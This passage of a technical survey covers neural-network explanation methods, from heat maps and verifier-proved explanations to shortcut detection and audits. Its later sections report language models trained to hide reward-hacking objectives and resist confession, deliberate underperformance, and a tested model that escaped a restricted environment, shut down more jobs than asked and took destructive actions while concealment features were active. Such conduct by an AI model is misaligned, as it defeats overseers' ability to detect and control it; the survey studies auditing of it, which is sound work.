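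The theorem does not cover linear models or methods that lack either property, though very few of those methods have guarantees of their own. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the gradient reliably answers the question when the change is small enough. The theorem is a worst-case result about all the functions that a type of network can represent, so heat maps might be more reliable for networks trained on real data.

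To find out, they trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and compared the attributions with the true effect of changing one input. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The image test changed single pixels in small pictures, where one pixel rarely matters much. Engineers read heat maps by region, so the test is weaker evidence about that use.

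*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when inputs occur together, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete (putting every pair in order) at once. In the simulator, the runway and the artefact always appear together, so two training runs can produce equally accurate detectors, one relying on the runway and the other on the artefact. A faithful ranking must reverse between the two detectors, so a ranking that stays the same is wrong about one of them unless it declares a tie. A supplier's heat maps may therefore change after retraining because the detector relies on different inputs, even if the method is working properly.

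Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the network directly. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a 5% change in one input can move the score by at least 0.01, and knows that the score never changes faster than the input does. Five evaluations at random points will detect such an effect with a probability of at least 92%, with no false alarms. For ten pixels changing together, such as those of a watermark, the number of evaluations needed rises to about 20,000, because it grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The calculation also needs a proven limit on how fast the score can change, and heat maps don't provide one.

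## Explanations that come with a proof

Heat maps show how much each pixel mattered, but usually offer no guarantee about what the network would do if the pixels changed. A verifier can provide one, because it is a program that proves facts about a network's output for every input in a range, not just those someone has tried. An engineer can use a verifier to build a different type of output-level explanation, which identifies inputs that, if held fixed, guarantee the same output however the other inputs vary within a stated range.

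### Sufficient and minimal sets

Let x be the image and ε the range. A set S of inputs is sufficient if the network gives the same category for every image x′ with

x′ᵢ = xᵢ for each i in S, and |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every other i.

Researchers also call such a set an abductive or robust explanation. Unlike masking, the definition needs no replacement value, because it covers every combination of values in the range.

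The set of all inputs is always sufficient but explains nothing. The useful sets are minimal, meaning that dropping any one input would break the guarantee. A minimal set is not necessarily the smallest one. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) give an example in *FAME* of a classifier for which {x₁} and {x₂, x₃} are both minimal.

The basic algorithm finds a minimal set in one pass through the inputs:

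1. Start with every input fixed.
2. Take the next input and ask the verifier whether the output can change when this input varies together with all those already freed.
3. If the output cannot change, free the input. Otherwise keep it fixed. Return to step 2 until no inputs remain.

Each input that stays fixed has a counterexample, an image that differs from the original only in that input and the ones freed before it, and that gets a different output. The inputs freed earlier are still free at the end, so also freeing the fixed input would allow the same counterexample. The set of fixed inputs is therefore minimal.

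The redundant runway detector computes f = 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂) and, in this example, reports a runway when the score is above 0.5. The runway x₁ and the simulator artefact x₂ are both at 1, and each may take any value from 0 to 1. If the algorithm starts with the runway, the score stays at 1 for every value of x₁ because x₂ is still 1, so the algorithm frees x₁. Freeing x₂ as well would allow (0, 0), where the score is 0, so x₂ stays fixed and the explanation is {artefact}. If the algorithm starts with the artefact, the explanation is {runway}. Both explanations are correct and minimal, but an assessor who runs the algorithm once sees only one.

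The detector min(x₁, x₂) needs both inputs, and the algorithm keeps both fixed whichever order it considers them in. This holds even at (0.9, 1), where integrated gradients gave the artefact an attribution of zero. As with preservation masks, though, an input left out of the set may still trigger a detection by itself.

The order in which pixels are tried also affects the size of the explanation. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) compared several orders on a small traffic-sign network. With the order used in *VeriX* (2022), an early verifier-based method, the explanations averaged 737 pixels. When they started with the pixels that could weaken the network's decision least, the average fell to 352.

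### How a verifier bounds an output

For a classifier, the verifier must show that the score of the reported category stays above every other score throughout the range. The simplest way is to pass intervals through the network instead of single numbers. In the runway detector, if x₂ is fixed at 1 and x₁ lies between 0 and 1, then 1 − x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 0. The cut-off turns every value in that interval into 0, so the score is always 1 and the proof is complete.

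Intervals become too wide when units depend on the same input. Suppose two units both output x, where x is between 0 and 1, and the network's score is 0.6 plus the first minus the second. The true score is always 0.6, but interval arithmetic treats the units as independent and gives a range from −0.4 to 1.6. Better verifiers therefore bound each unit with straight-line functions of the inputs, so that the two copies of x cancel.

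The cut-off at zero limits this method too. If a unit's sum z can be anywhere from −1 to 1, its output max(0, z) is not a straight line, so the verifier uses straight-line bounds instead. The output is at least 0, at least z and at most (z + 1)/2. These bounds also allow values the unit cannot produce, and this looseness accumulates from layer to layer. Loose bounds never produce a false proof, but they can prevent the verifier from proving something true.

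When the bounds are inconclusive, the verifier picks a unit whose sign is uncertain and splits the problem into two cases, z ≥ 0 and z < 0. The unit's output is linear in each case, so the bounds tighten. Meanwhile, a gradient-based search looks for a counterexample. With k uncertain units there are up to 2ᵏ cases, which is about a million for 20 units and 10³⁰ for 100. Most problems need far fewer, but *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) notes that these verification problems are NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Engineers set a time limit, and the verifier returns one of three results: proved, counterexample found, or unresolved.

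The basic algorithm needs one such query for every input. A handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard test collection, has 784 pixels.

### Making the proofs faster

De Palma and colleagues shortened the process in three ways. Their program, FaVeX, first tries to free pixels in large batches and switches to single pixels once that stops working. It reuses the case splits from one query in the next, which usually differs by only one pixel. It also starts each search for a counterexample from the input that came closest to being one in the previous search.

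They also changed the definition of an explanation. Under the usual definition, a pixel stays fixed, as if it mattered, when its query runs out of time. Under the new one, the program labels that pixel "unknown" and lets it vary in later queries, which makes counterexamples easier to find. The final explanation separates pixels with a counterexample from unresolved ones. In an example with nine inputs, the usual method kept inputs 6, 7 and 9, although only input 6 had a counterexample. The new method kept inputs 6, 7, 8 and 9, with counterexamples for all but 7. But the counterexample for input 8 may depend on also changing input 7, and the usual method had proved that input 8 could safely vary while input 7 stayed fixed.

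The table gives average results for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. The earlier method is the batch search from VeriX+, a successor to *VeriX*, run with the same verifier. The range is a fraction of full brightness.

| Units in the network | Range | Pixels in the explanation | Earlier method | FaVeX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±2/255 | 204 | 198 s | 14 s |
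| 24,600 | ±8/255 | 462 | 1,367 s | 1,151 s |
| 230,000 | ±16/255 | 733 | 8,284 s | 6,533 s |

The FaVeX algorithm saves the most time on problems that were already manageable. On the largest network, it saved about 5% of the 6,869 seconds needed to test one pixel at a time. It did better on MNIST digits, where it cut the time for the same type of network from 7,980 to 4,447 seconds. The new definition made a bigger difference. With the usual definition, FaVeX needed seven hours for each CIFAR-10 photograph on the largest network and found no counterexamples. The results for that network come from only three images per collection.

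Boumazouza and colleagues, some of them at Airbus, free many pixels with a single calculation. They use the straight-line bounds to calculate how much each pixel could narrow the gap between the reported category and a rival. Pixels can be freed together if their combined effect is smaller than the gap for every rival category. For example, if the gap is at least 7 and three pixels could narrow it by 1, 2 and 3, the method can free all three, because a gap of at least 1 remains. A fourth pixel that could narrow it by 5 must be left for a later step. Testing pixels separately and then freeing all the harmless ones together would be unsound, as the runway detector shows, because either of its inputs can vary alone but not both.

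On a convolutional traffic-sign network, with a range of ±0.01, this method produced sufficient sets averaging 322 pixels in 7.4 seconds, while VeriX+ took 185 seconds and averaged 338 pixels. The fast sets are sufficient but not necessarily minimal, and a final exact check raised the time to 138 seconds. On a fully connected traffic-sign network, the final sets were slightly larger than those from VeriX+ (333 pixels against 313).

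*Explaining, Fast and Slow* instead builds a smaller, abstract network for which any sufficient set is also sufficient for the original. It then refines the smaller network until the explanation is minimal for both networks.

### A guarantee against one dangerous mistake

*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) presents ViTaX, a method that lets the engineer choose which mistake to rule out. This matters because mistaking a stop sign for a 60 km/h limit is much worse than mistaking it for a "no passing" sign. ViTaX ranks the pixels by the gradient of the dangerous category's score, then searches for the longest run of top-ranked pixels that can all vary by ε without that score reaching the score of the correct category. Each query halves the remaining possibilities, so 784 pixels take about ten queries instead of 784.

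The highlighted pixels vary while the rest of the image stays fixed, which is the opposite of a sufficient set. The guarantee is that the network will not rank 60 km/h above stop even if these pixels change by up to ε. It does not rule out a change to some third category. Keeping the highlighted pixels does not secure the output either. When the researchers kept them and replaced the rest of a traffic-sign image with content from the dangerous category, the output avoided that category only 70% of the time, compared with 93% for explanations from *VeriX*.

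ViTaX took 12 seconds per image on a fully connected MNIST network and 47 seconds on a convolutional traffic-sign network, against 700 and 1,536 seconds for *VeriX*. The comparison somewhat favours ViTaX, because ruling out one category for one ranked list is an easier problem. For a given range, a larger set is a stronger guarantee because more pixels can change safely, yet Wang and colleagues count ViTaX's smaller explanations (121 and 31 pixels on average) as an advantage. In one of their tests, a faster verifier with looser bounds reduced the average set from 130 pixels to 111 because it could prove less.

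Wang and colleagues also ran ViTaX on larger MNIST networks, including one with about 694,000 weights, in under 70 seconds per image. These results carry a weaker, statistical guarantee because they rely on a different method, CP-Star, from *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025). Hashemi and colleagues developed it for networks that label every pixel of a scene, which are too large for ordinary verifiers. The method samples altered images from the range, records the network's outputs and constructs a region that should contain most future outputs. If the region contains the outputs for all of 3,000 independent samples, for example, one can be 95% confident that it will contain at least 99.9% of further outputs from the same distribution. The remaining 0.1% may include the alteration that makes the network read a stop sign as a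 speed limit. An assessor should therefore record which method produced a "verified" explanation, because only an ordinary verifier covers every image in the range.

### Certified heat maps

Tiny changes to an image can alter a heat map considerably while the network's output stays the same. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify which parts of a map would survive such changes. Their method works with any heat-map technique and needs no verifier:

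1. Add random noise to the image, with a standard deviation σ of 0.15, and compute a heat map. Do this 100 times.
2. In each map, mark the top K% of pixels as important and the rest as unimportant.
3. Certify a pixel as important, or as unimportant, if a statistical test shows that it would get that label in more than a share τ of all noisy maps. Otherwise leave it undecided.

The certified labels then stay the same for any change to the image smaller than the radius

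R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With τ = 0.75, R is 0.15 × 0.674, or about 0.10. The certificate has a confidence of 99.9%, because the method estimates the shares from samples.

The radius limits the square root of the sum of all squared changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a single colour value can change by 0.10, or about 26 of 255 brightness levels, if the others stay the same. If all 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 image change equally, each can change by only 0.00026, or about a fifteenth of one level, so even slight fog would far exceed the radius.

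Anani and colleagues tested 12 heat-map techniques on five ImageNet networks. RISE and layer-wise relevance propagation gave the best balance between certified pixels and correct location. Almost nothing in the maps from integrated gradients and gradient × input could be certified at the level of input pixels. Certification needs a lot of computation, since RISE with the 6,000 masks used here takes 600,000 runs of the network per image.

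A certificate shows that the averaged map is stable, but not that the network relies on the marked pixels. The researchers tested whether maps mark the right place by using grids of four photographs from different categories, where a good map should mark the photograph that matches the category being explained. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation, computed at the last layer of convolutional networks, had some of the highest certification rates but located the right photograph no better than chance. Their maps were nearly constant grid patterns, which noise hardly affects. A supplier who reports the share of certified pixels should therefore also report a test of faithfulness.

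### Small ranges and large explanations

The sufficient sets in these experiments allow the other pixels to vary by between 0.01 of full brightness, which is less than three of 255 levels, and 0.25. For the crossing detector, such a proof might cover slightly faded stripes, but not stripes that have worn away. Masking, by contrast, makes large changes but tests only a few of the possible replacements.

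A small range can also hide a shortcut. In the clear simulator image, when both inputs vary by ε, the redundant runway detector's lowest possible score is the smaller of 1 and 2 − 2ε, which stays above 0.5 for every ε below 0.75. The algorithm therefore frees both inputs and returns an empty set. This result is correct, because no change of that size matters, but it doesn't reveal the artefact. Widening the range would expose it, but in a real network a wider range leaves more units with an uncertain sign, so proofs take longer and more queries go unresolved.

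Explanations for images also tend to be too large to read. The 733 pixels in the last row of the table are 72% of a CIFAR-10 photograph, and the 467 that had counterexamples cover nearly half of it. De Palma and colleagues call the usual explanations for their largest network too coarse to be meaningful, even though they consider the network small by the standards of real applications and its training was designed to make verification easier. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so one explanation would take 35 days if every single-pixel query ran to a 60-second limit.

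Assessors can avoid most of these queries by choosing the set themselves. For example, the masking test that hides the whole runway has a provable version, in which the engineer holds the background fixed and uses a verifier to check whether any values of the runway's pixels can make the detection disappear. For the redundant detector, the verifier would prove that none can. The proof covers only what the network does, so somebody has to specify which pixels ought to matter before this result can be identified as a fault.

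## How well the techniques find faults in practice

An explanation can describe a network accurately without helping anyone find its faults. Engineers may want to confirm a fault they already suspect, such as reliance on painted stripes, discover one that nobody suspects, or show that a fault does not exist, as a safety case usually requires. Success at confirming suspected faults is weak evidence that a technique can discover or rule out faults.

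### A horse classifier that relied on a source tag

The best-known discovery appears in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), the horse was responding to the questioner's facial expressions and could not answer without seeing a face.

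Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs in 20 categories. One was a neural network and the other a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that uses statistics of small image patches. Both recognised horses accurately in the test photographs. Heat maps computed with layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted the horse and its rider for the neural network, but for the Fisher vector classifier they were brightest in the lower left corner, over a tag giving the photograph's source. The researchers then looked through the collection and found that the tag, which nobody had noticed before, appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures and was distinctive of that category.

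Two image edits confirmed the fault. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's output but hardly changed the neural network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". Lapuschkin and colleagues expected the classifier to fail on horses in the real world, but the study did not measure accuracy on photographs from other sources, so it is uncertain how much accuracy would fall. Four-fifths of the horse pictures had no tag, so the classifier must have recognised many of them by other cues.

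Reading heat maps one at a time is slow, so the researchers also developed SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis). It computes a heat map for every image in a category and groups similar maps for a person to examine. The grouping uses spectral clustering, in which large gaps between the eigenvalues of a similarity matrix indicate distinct groups. SpRAy showed that the Fisher vector classifier recognised horses in four ways: by the horse and rider, by hurdles and other riding equipment, by the tag in upright pictures, and by the tag in wide ones.

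SpRAy also exposed a fault in the neural network. The network accepts only square images, so the software pads the edges of other pictures. Around aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learnt to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding method strongly affected the output. The researchers had already inspected heat maps for all 20 categories by hand without noticing this. Their failure to notice it is at least as instructive as the discovery of the tag for an assessor who plans to look at a few hundred maps.

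Both shortcuts were at the edge of the picture, where nothing relevant to the category should appear. If the classifier had relied on the bridle instead, the heat map would have highlighted part of the horse's head and probably raised no suspicion.

### COVID-19 models that relied on markers and borders

In 2020, many research groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such networks from the same kind of data in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020). Their 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 negative images came from one American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore also distinguished positive images from negative ones.

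The networks did well on new images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in and around Valencia. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did badly on the first collection. DeGrave and colleagues ruled out some other explanations by showing that the drop remained when they used simpler networks and when they counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

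They then computed heat maps with Expected Gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baseline images instead of using one. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the letters marking the left or right side of the body, arrows and other annotations, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. In one positive image, the brightest areas were the two bottom corners.

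The researchers checked this in two ways. First, they trained generative networks to turn negative images into positive-looking ones and vice versa. These networks changed the lungs, as a doctor would expect, but often also added or removed side markers and altered the brightness of the borders. Second, they edited images by hand, in one case swapping the side markers of a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four of these swaps raised the negative image's odds more, and none lowered the positive image's odds as much.

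A drop in performance on new data, rather than the heat maps, revealed that the networks were faulty. The researchers then looked for the shortcuts, as Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays* recounts. The way the data had been collected was also a reason for suspicion. The heat maps helped to identify which cues were responsible, and the swaps confirmed some of them.

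The study nevertheless contains one of the best arguments for explanations. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of a COVID-negative image raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 about 700-fold. The difference in patient positioning that created this shortcut also existed in the Spanish data, so a network could get part of its score at a new hospital in the same way. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of disease, and that a test on outside data can miss such faults. Imaging Technology News reported evidence that several hospitals had installed one of the faulty networks, COVID-Net, though it was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

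Engineers can also look for shortcuts in the data before they have a network to explain. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses classifiers that each test for one property of an image. If a classifier for sharpness can separate the COVID-19 images from the rest, sharpness is a possible shortcut. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely available collection, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Such shortcuts affect the whole image, so a heat map would have no particular place to mark, as with the sepia tone in the LIME example. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* also recommends checking the data first, and warns that adding more images does not necessarily prevent shortcut learning.

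### Planted shortcuts unknown to the analyst

Published discoveries give no success rate, because nobody knows how many faults the same techniques missed. To measure one, researchers plant a fault and test whether a technique reveals it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. During training, they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images of one chosen category. They then added the same signal to clean images of other categories. They counted a network as faulty if its predictions switched to the chosen category for more than 85% of these images, and as sound if fewer than 10% switched, whichever signal was added.

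They compared heat maps using a similarity score, which is 1 for identical images and below 0.005 for unrelated photographs. They treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table shows the results for the hospital tag in hand X-rays.

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
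| Tagged images: faulty network's map and a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tagged images: sound network's map and a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Clean images: faulty network's map and sound network's map | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The faulty network's maps highlighted the tag, so they could help confirm a suspected fault. But the sound network's maps also resembled the tag fairly closely, although that network did not rely on it. With the dog photographs, the plain gradient gave a higher score for the sound network (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore poor evidence of a fault until somebody removes the tag and measures the change in output, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did.

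The test on clean images simulates the position of an analyst who does not know about the tag and has no tagged pictures to inspect. Guided Backpropagation produced very similar maps for the faulty and sound networks, so it would not have revealed the fault. The other methods' maps were only weakly similar, but an analyst with one network has no sound version to compare it with, and maps from two sound networks may also differ. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that none of the methods reliably reveals an unknown shortcut. All of them also performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the analyst knew to look for it.

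Concept activation vectors gave fewer false alarms. They detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts, but not the blur. If the analyst tested only ordinary medical concepts, the faulty network's results looked like those of the sound network. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) gives a more positive view of finding unknown shortcuts. It proposes a score for comparing explanations of any type, and its subtitle includes the claim that some "may be effective" for this purpose. However, a person may still overlook a difference that a score can measure.

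Adebayo and colleagues therefore also ran a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Each participant said whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned only one of the two groups about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Sound network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warning |
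|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation vectors | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who had a warning and saw concept results rejected the faulty network. Without a warning, each type of explanation lowered the faulty network's median rating from 4 to 3, which is more cautious but not a rejection. One-point differences are hard to interpret, because participants who had a warning but no explanation rated the sound network below the faulty one.

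### Planted triggers in an image network

Heat maps can reveal a fault only in images that somebody already has, while synthetic images might show what triggers a fault even when no example is available. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested both approaches on ResNet-50. They planted 12 triggers, each making the network report a particular wrong category. Four were small pasted pictures, such as a smiley face that made the network label any image a bullfrog. Four were visual styles, such as the texture of elephant skin spread over the whole image. The other four were ordinary objects, such as a fork that made the network report a cicada.

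The researchers planted the triggers by altering or relabelling a small share of the training images, about one in 3,000 for each pasted picture or style. On test images, the pasted pictures and styles worked 82% to 100% of the time, and the ordinary objects 31% to 43%.

Casper and colleagues tested 16 heat-map methods on images that contained a pasted trigger, an advantage that a real analyst would lack, and measured how well each map matched the trigger's position. Most of the methods did not clearly do better than a simple edge detector.

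They next tested nine ways of synthesising images that lead to the wrong category. For each method, 100 people saw its ten best pictures for every trigger and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Another 100 people saw the pictures from all nine methods together. With any single method, people chose correctly no more than half of the time on average. The standard form of activation maximisation did very poorly. Pictures of inner units were less helpful than pictures of the output unit, possibly because inner units also respond to many things unrelated to the trigger. No method worked for styles.

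The best methods came from research on attacking networks. One searches for a patch that changes the network's answer on many images, and uses an image generator to keep the patch recognisable. Another, SNAFUE, looks for natural pictures that produce activations similar to those from such patches, then pastes them into photographs to see which fool the network. These methods are useful for safety because each result is a failure that an engineer can reproduce. Combining all nine methods gave the highest average, though not by a statistically significant margin, and different methods succeeded on different triggers. Casper and colleagues therefore recommend using several tools together.

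In some ways, the test was easier than a real search. Participants chose from eight options, and the methods targeted the affected category, whereas a real analyst would have a thousand categories to search. Planted triggers also tend to produce unusually strong associations, so natural faults may be harder to find. Every question had a right answer, so the survey could not measure how often the pictures would suggest a fault in a sound network.

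Casper and colleagues also observe that interpretability tools have found relatively few previously unknown bugs. The source tag and the blue padding are among the exceptions.

### Auditing language models for hidden behaviour

In the image tests, the experimenters chose the method and the pictures. Tests of whole audits, in which investigators decide what to try, have mostly used language models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded answers, and to conceal that objective. Four teams who did not know the objective investigated the model with various auditing tools, and three of them found it. The result is encouraging, but with only four teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The same people cannot repeat the exercise once they know the answer.

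In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced human teams with an AI agent so that they could run the exercise thousands of times. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, including a subtle preference for Russia's interests and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents that described it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models. The agent questioned each model 16 times with each set of tools, and ended each run by listing ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

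With ordinary conversation alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The most successful tools raised this to between 52% and 58%. They had another language model write many varied prompts and returned the tested model's answers, without using the tested model's internals.

Inspecting the model's internals helped only with some models. When the researchers had planted the behaviour with documents and used the weaker training against confession, the five tools that use internals raised the agent's average success rate from 40% to 47%. They made little difference for models trained on conversations. With the stronger training against confession, they lowered success by three to four percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on average, but in one case they raised the number of runs in which the agent found a bias against AI regulation from one to eight out of 16.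 The active features related to regulation and to criticism of government, which gave the agent topics to ask about. With other tools, the agent found the same bias in 14 or 15 runs.

The agent did not always use the right evidence when a tool provided it. For a model that cheated on programming problems, the sparse autoencoder identified features for the input and output formats of competition problems, yet the agent asked only general questions about puzzles and coding. Tools could also mislead the agent. One tool adjusted a model's activations to make it more honest, but the adjusted models often confessed to faults they did not have, and success with this tool fell to 22%. A safety assessor would also need to know the number of false accusations, because the scoring did not penalise wrong guesses and a successful run could include nine of them.

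The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and a more capable one might use the same evidence better. Sheshadri and colleagues also mention an earlier exercise in which access to inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. Access to internals may therefore matter more when a model's answers reveal little.

The way researchers plant a fault can also affect how well a technique finds it. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that many deliberately faulty language models had lost general abilities during training. They retrained 80 of these models to follow the same hidden rules, using pairs of preferred and rejected answers instead of examples to imitate. They then tested nine inspection tools on the old and new versions. One was the logit lens, which converts an inner layer's output into word predictions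 as if that layer were the last. Its results improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most.

In a separate set of 19 models, the logit lens also worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Some benchmarks may therefore underestimate a tool because they test it on damaged models. Benchmarks can also overestimate a tool, because some training methods leave obvious traces in the activations that make the fault too easy to find. Wang and colleagues also released medical models with planted biases, such as a tendency to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, and again found that auditors' success depended on how well the models had kept their original abilities.

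The same concern applies to images. When Casper and colleagues planted their triggers in ResNet-50, its accuracy on clean photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points, so the network they tested was slightly different from the one they had set out to study.

### Inspection before a model's release

Some AI laboratories now inspect a model's internals before releasing it. Anthropic did so for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the methods, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and used gradients to pick out the features that influenced the output. The labels for these features included "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion".

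The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that, in testing, one early version of the model escaped from a restricted environment and then published how it had done so. Another shut down more jobs than the user had asked it to. *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the alignment tests, reports that features for rule-breaking and concealment were regularly active during such actions, even when the model's written reasoning showed no sign of either.

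In its June 2026 report on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic similarly found that the models sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicated awareness "that these actions are transgressive". The behaviour was already visible, and inspection added information about its cause. A model that oversteps because it misunderstood its instructions needs a different remedy from one that represents its action as forbidden and takes it anyway. But a feature labelled "concealment" may also be active when a model is only processing the idea of concealment, so the conclusion depends on whether the label is accurate and on evidence that the feature affected the action.

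In its November 2026 report on Mythos 5.2, Anthropic attempts to measure how evaluation awareness affects the model's behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the procedure. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews the transcript of each test conversation, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects a state, such as treating the situation as a test, to a specific choice the model made. For that state, 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

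cheema, a commentator on the forum LessWrong, objects that the report gives little indication of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, either in direction or in size. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the test results are too favourable. There is a further difficulty with the 43%. In a planted-fault experiment, the researchers know which models are faulty and can count mistakes, but nobody knows the true share of these transcripts in which awareness influenced a choice. The increase may be informative if the procedure stayed the same, but the error in each figure is unknown.

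### What a clean result is worth

*Section 4a* also notes that the assessment of Mythos Preview found no coherent misaligned goals but concluded that the remaining risk was not negligible. To interpret such a negative result, readers need to know how often the same procedure would have missed a fault.

Let p be the probability of a fault before the audit, d the share of faulty models in which the audit finds the fault, and f the share of sound models in which it raises a false alarm. After an audit that finds nothing, the probability of a fault is

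p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

Suppose p is 20% and there are no false alarms. With a detection rate of 58%, the best in *AuditBench*, a clean audit lowers the probability of a fault from 20% to 9.5%. With the 35.5% detection rate of ordinary conversation alone, a clean audit lowers it only to 14%. If the audit also raises alarms for 30% of sound models, a clean audit with the best tool lowers the probability to 13%. If the audit raises alarms equally often for faulty and sound models, the probability stays at 20%. All 56 models in *AuditBench* had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark does not provide the false-alarm rate, f.

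A technique that finds one fault in three and gives many false alarms can still be useful for finding leads if engineers can test each lead quickly. For example, they can cut a tag out of an X-ray and run the network again in seconds, and a fault confirmed this way is real whatever the technique's average success rate. A low detection rate matters more when engineers want to rule out a fault, because the technique may have missed it and they can only edit inputs to test for shortcuts that someone has noticed.

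A manufacturer could estimate d and f for its own runway detector procedure by training some copies on images with a simulator artefact and others on images without it, then giving them to analysts who do not know which are which. If the analysts found the artefact in all of 29 independently trained faulty copies, the manufacturer could be 95% confident of a detection rate above 90%. It would need new analysts or new artefacts for later trials, because anyone who had found an artefact would know to look for it again. The result would apply only to faults like those planted.

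## Explanations shown to pilots, clinicians and other operators

A pilot who doubts a runway detector's output on approach must quickly accept or override it. The pilot usually knows little about machine learning and cannot edit the image and rerun the network, as an analyst would. An explanation helps only if it leads the pilot to accept more of the correct outputs or reject more of the wrong ones. Even a faithful heat map may do neither if the pilot cannot tell a good map from a bad one.

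### EASA's five attributes

EASA calls explanations given to users "operational explainability". In its 2024 concept paper, the need for them depends on how much authority the system has. A better traffic display requires no new explanations, because the pilot works as before. An assistant that proposes a diversion airport has to provide an explanation, because the pilot must judge the proposal. A fully autonomous aircraft has no user who would need one.

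The paper lists five attributes of an operational explanation. The weather and landing-gear examples in the table come from EASA, and the others apply its objectives to similar situations.

| Attribute | What the explanation needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability | A clear and unambiguous form | "Runway edge hidden by cloud" instead of a map of pixel scores |
| Relevance | Information that helps the user judge the output | The source of the weather data, since sources differ in their values and reliability |
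| Level of abstraction | Detail that suits the task, the situation and the user's expertise | One line during an approach, but a full comparison of routes in cruise |
| Timeliness | Delivery when the user needs it | Notice before the system lowers the landing gear, which affects the aircraft's performance |
| Validity | A correct account of the output | "Runway markings found" only if the detector relied on the markings |

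Validity is the attribute closest to faithfulness, and the only one for which EASA suggests no means of compliance. This gap is serious because an explanation can have the other four attributes and still be false. A short, clear and timely message that the detector has found the runway markings would be dangerous if the detector had responded to something else.

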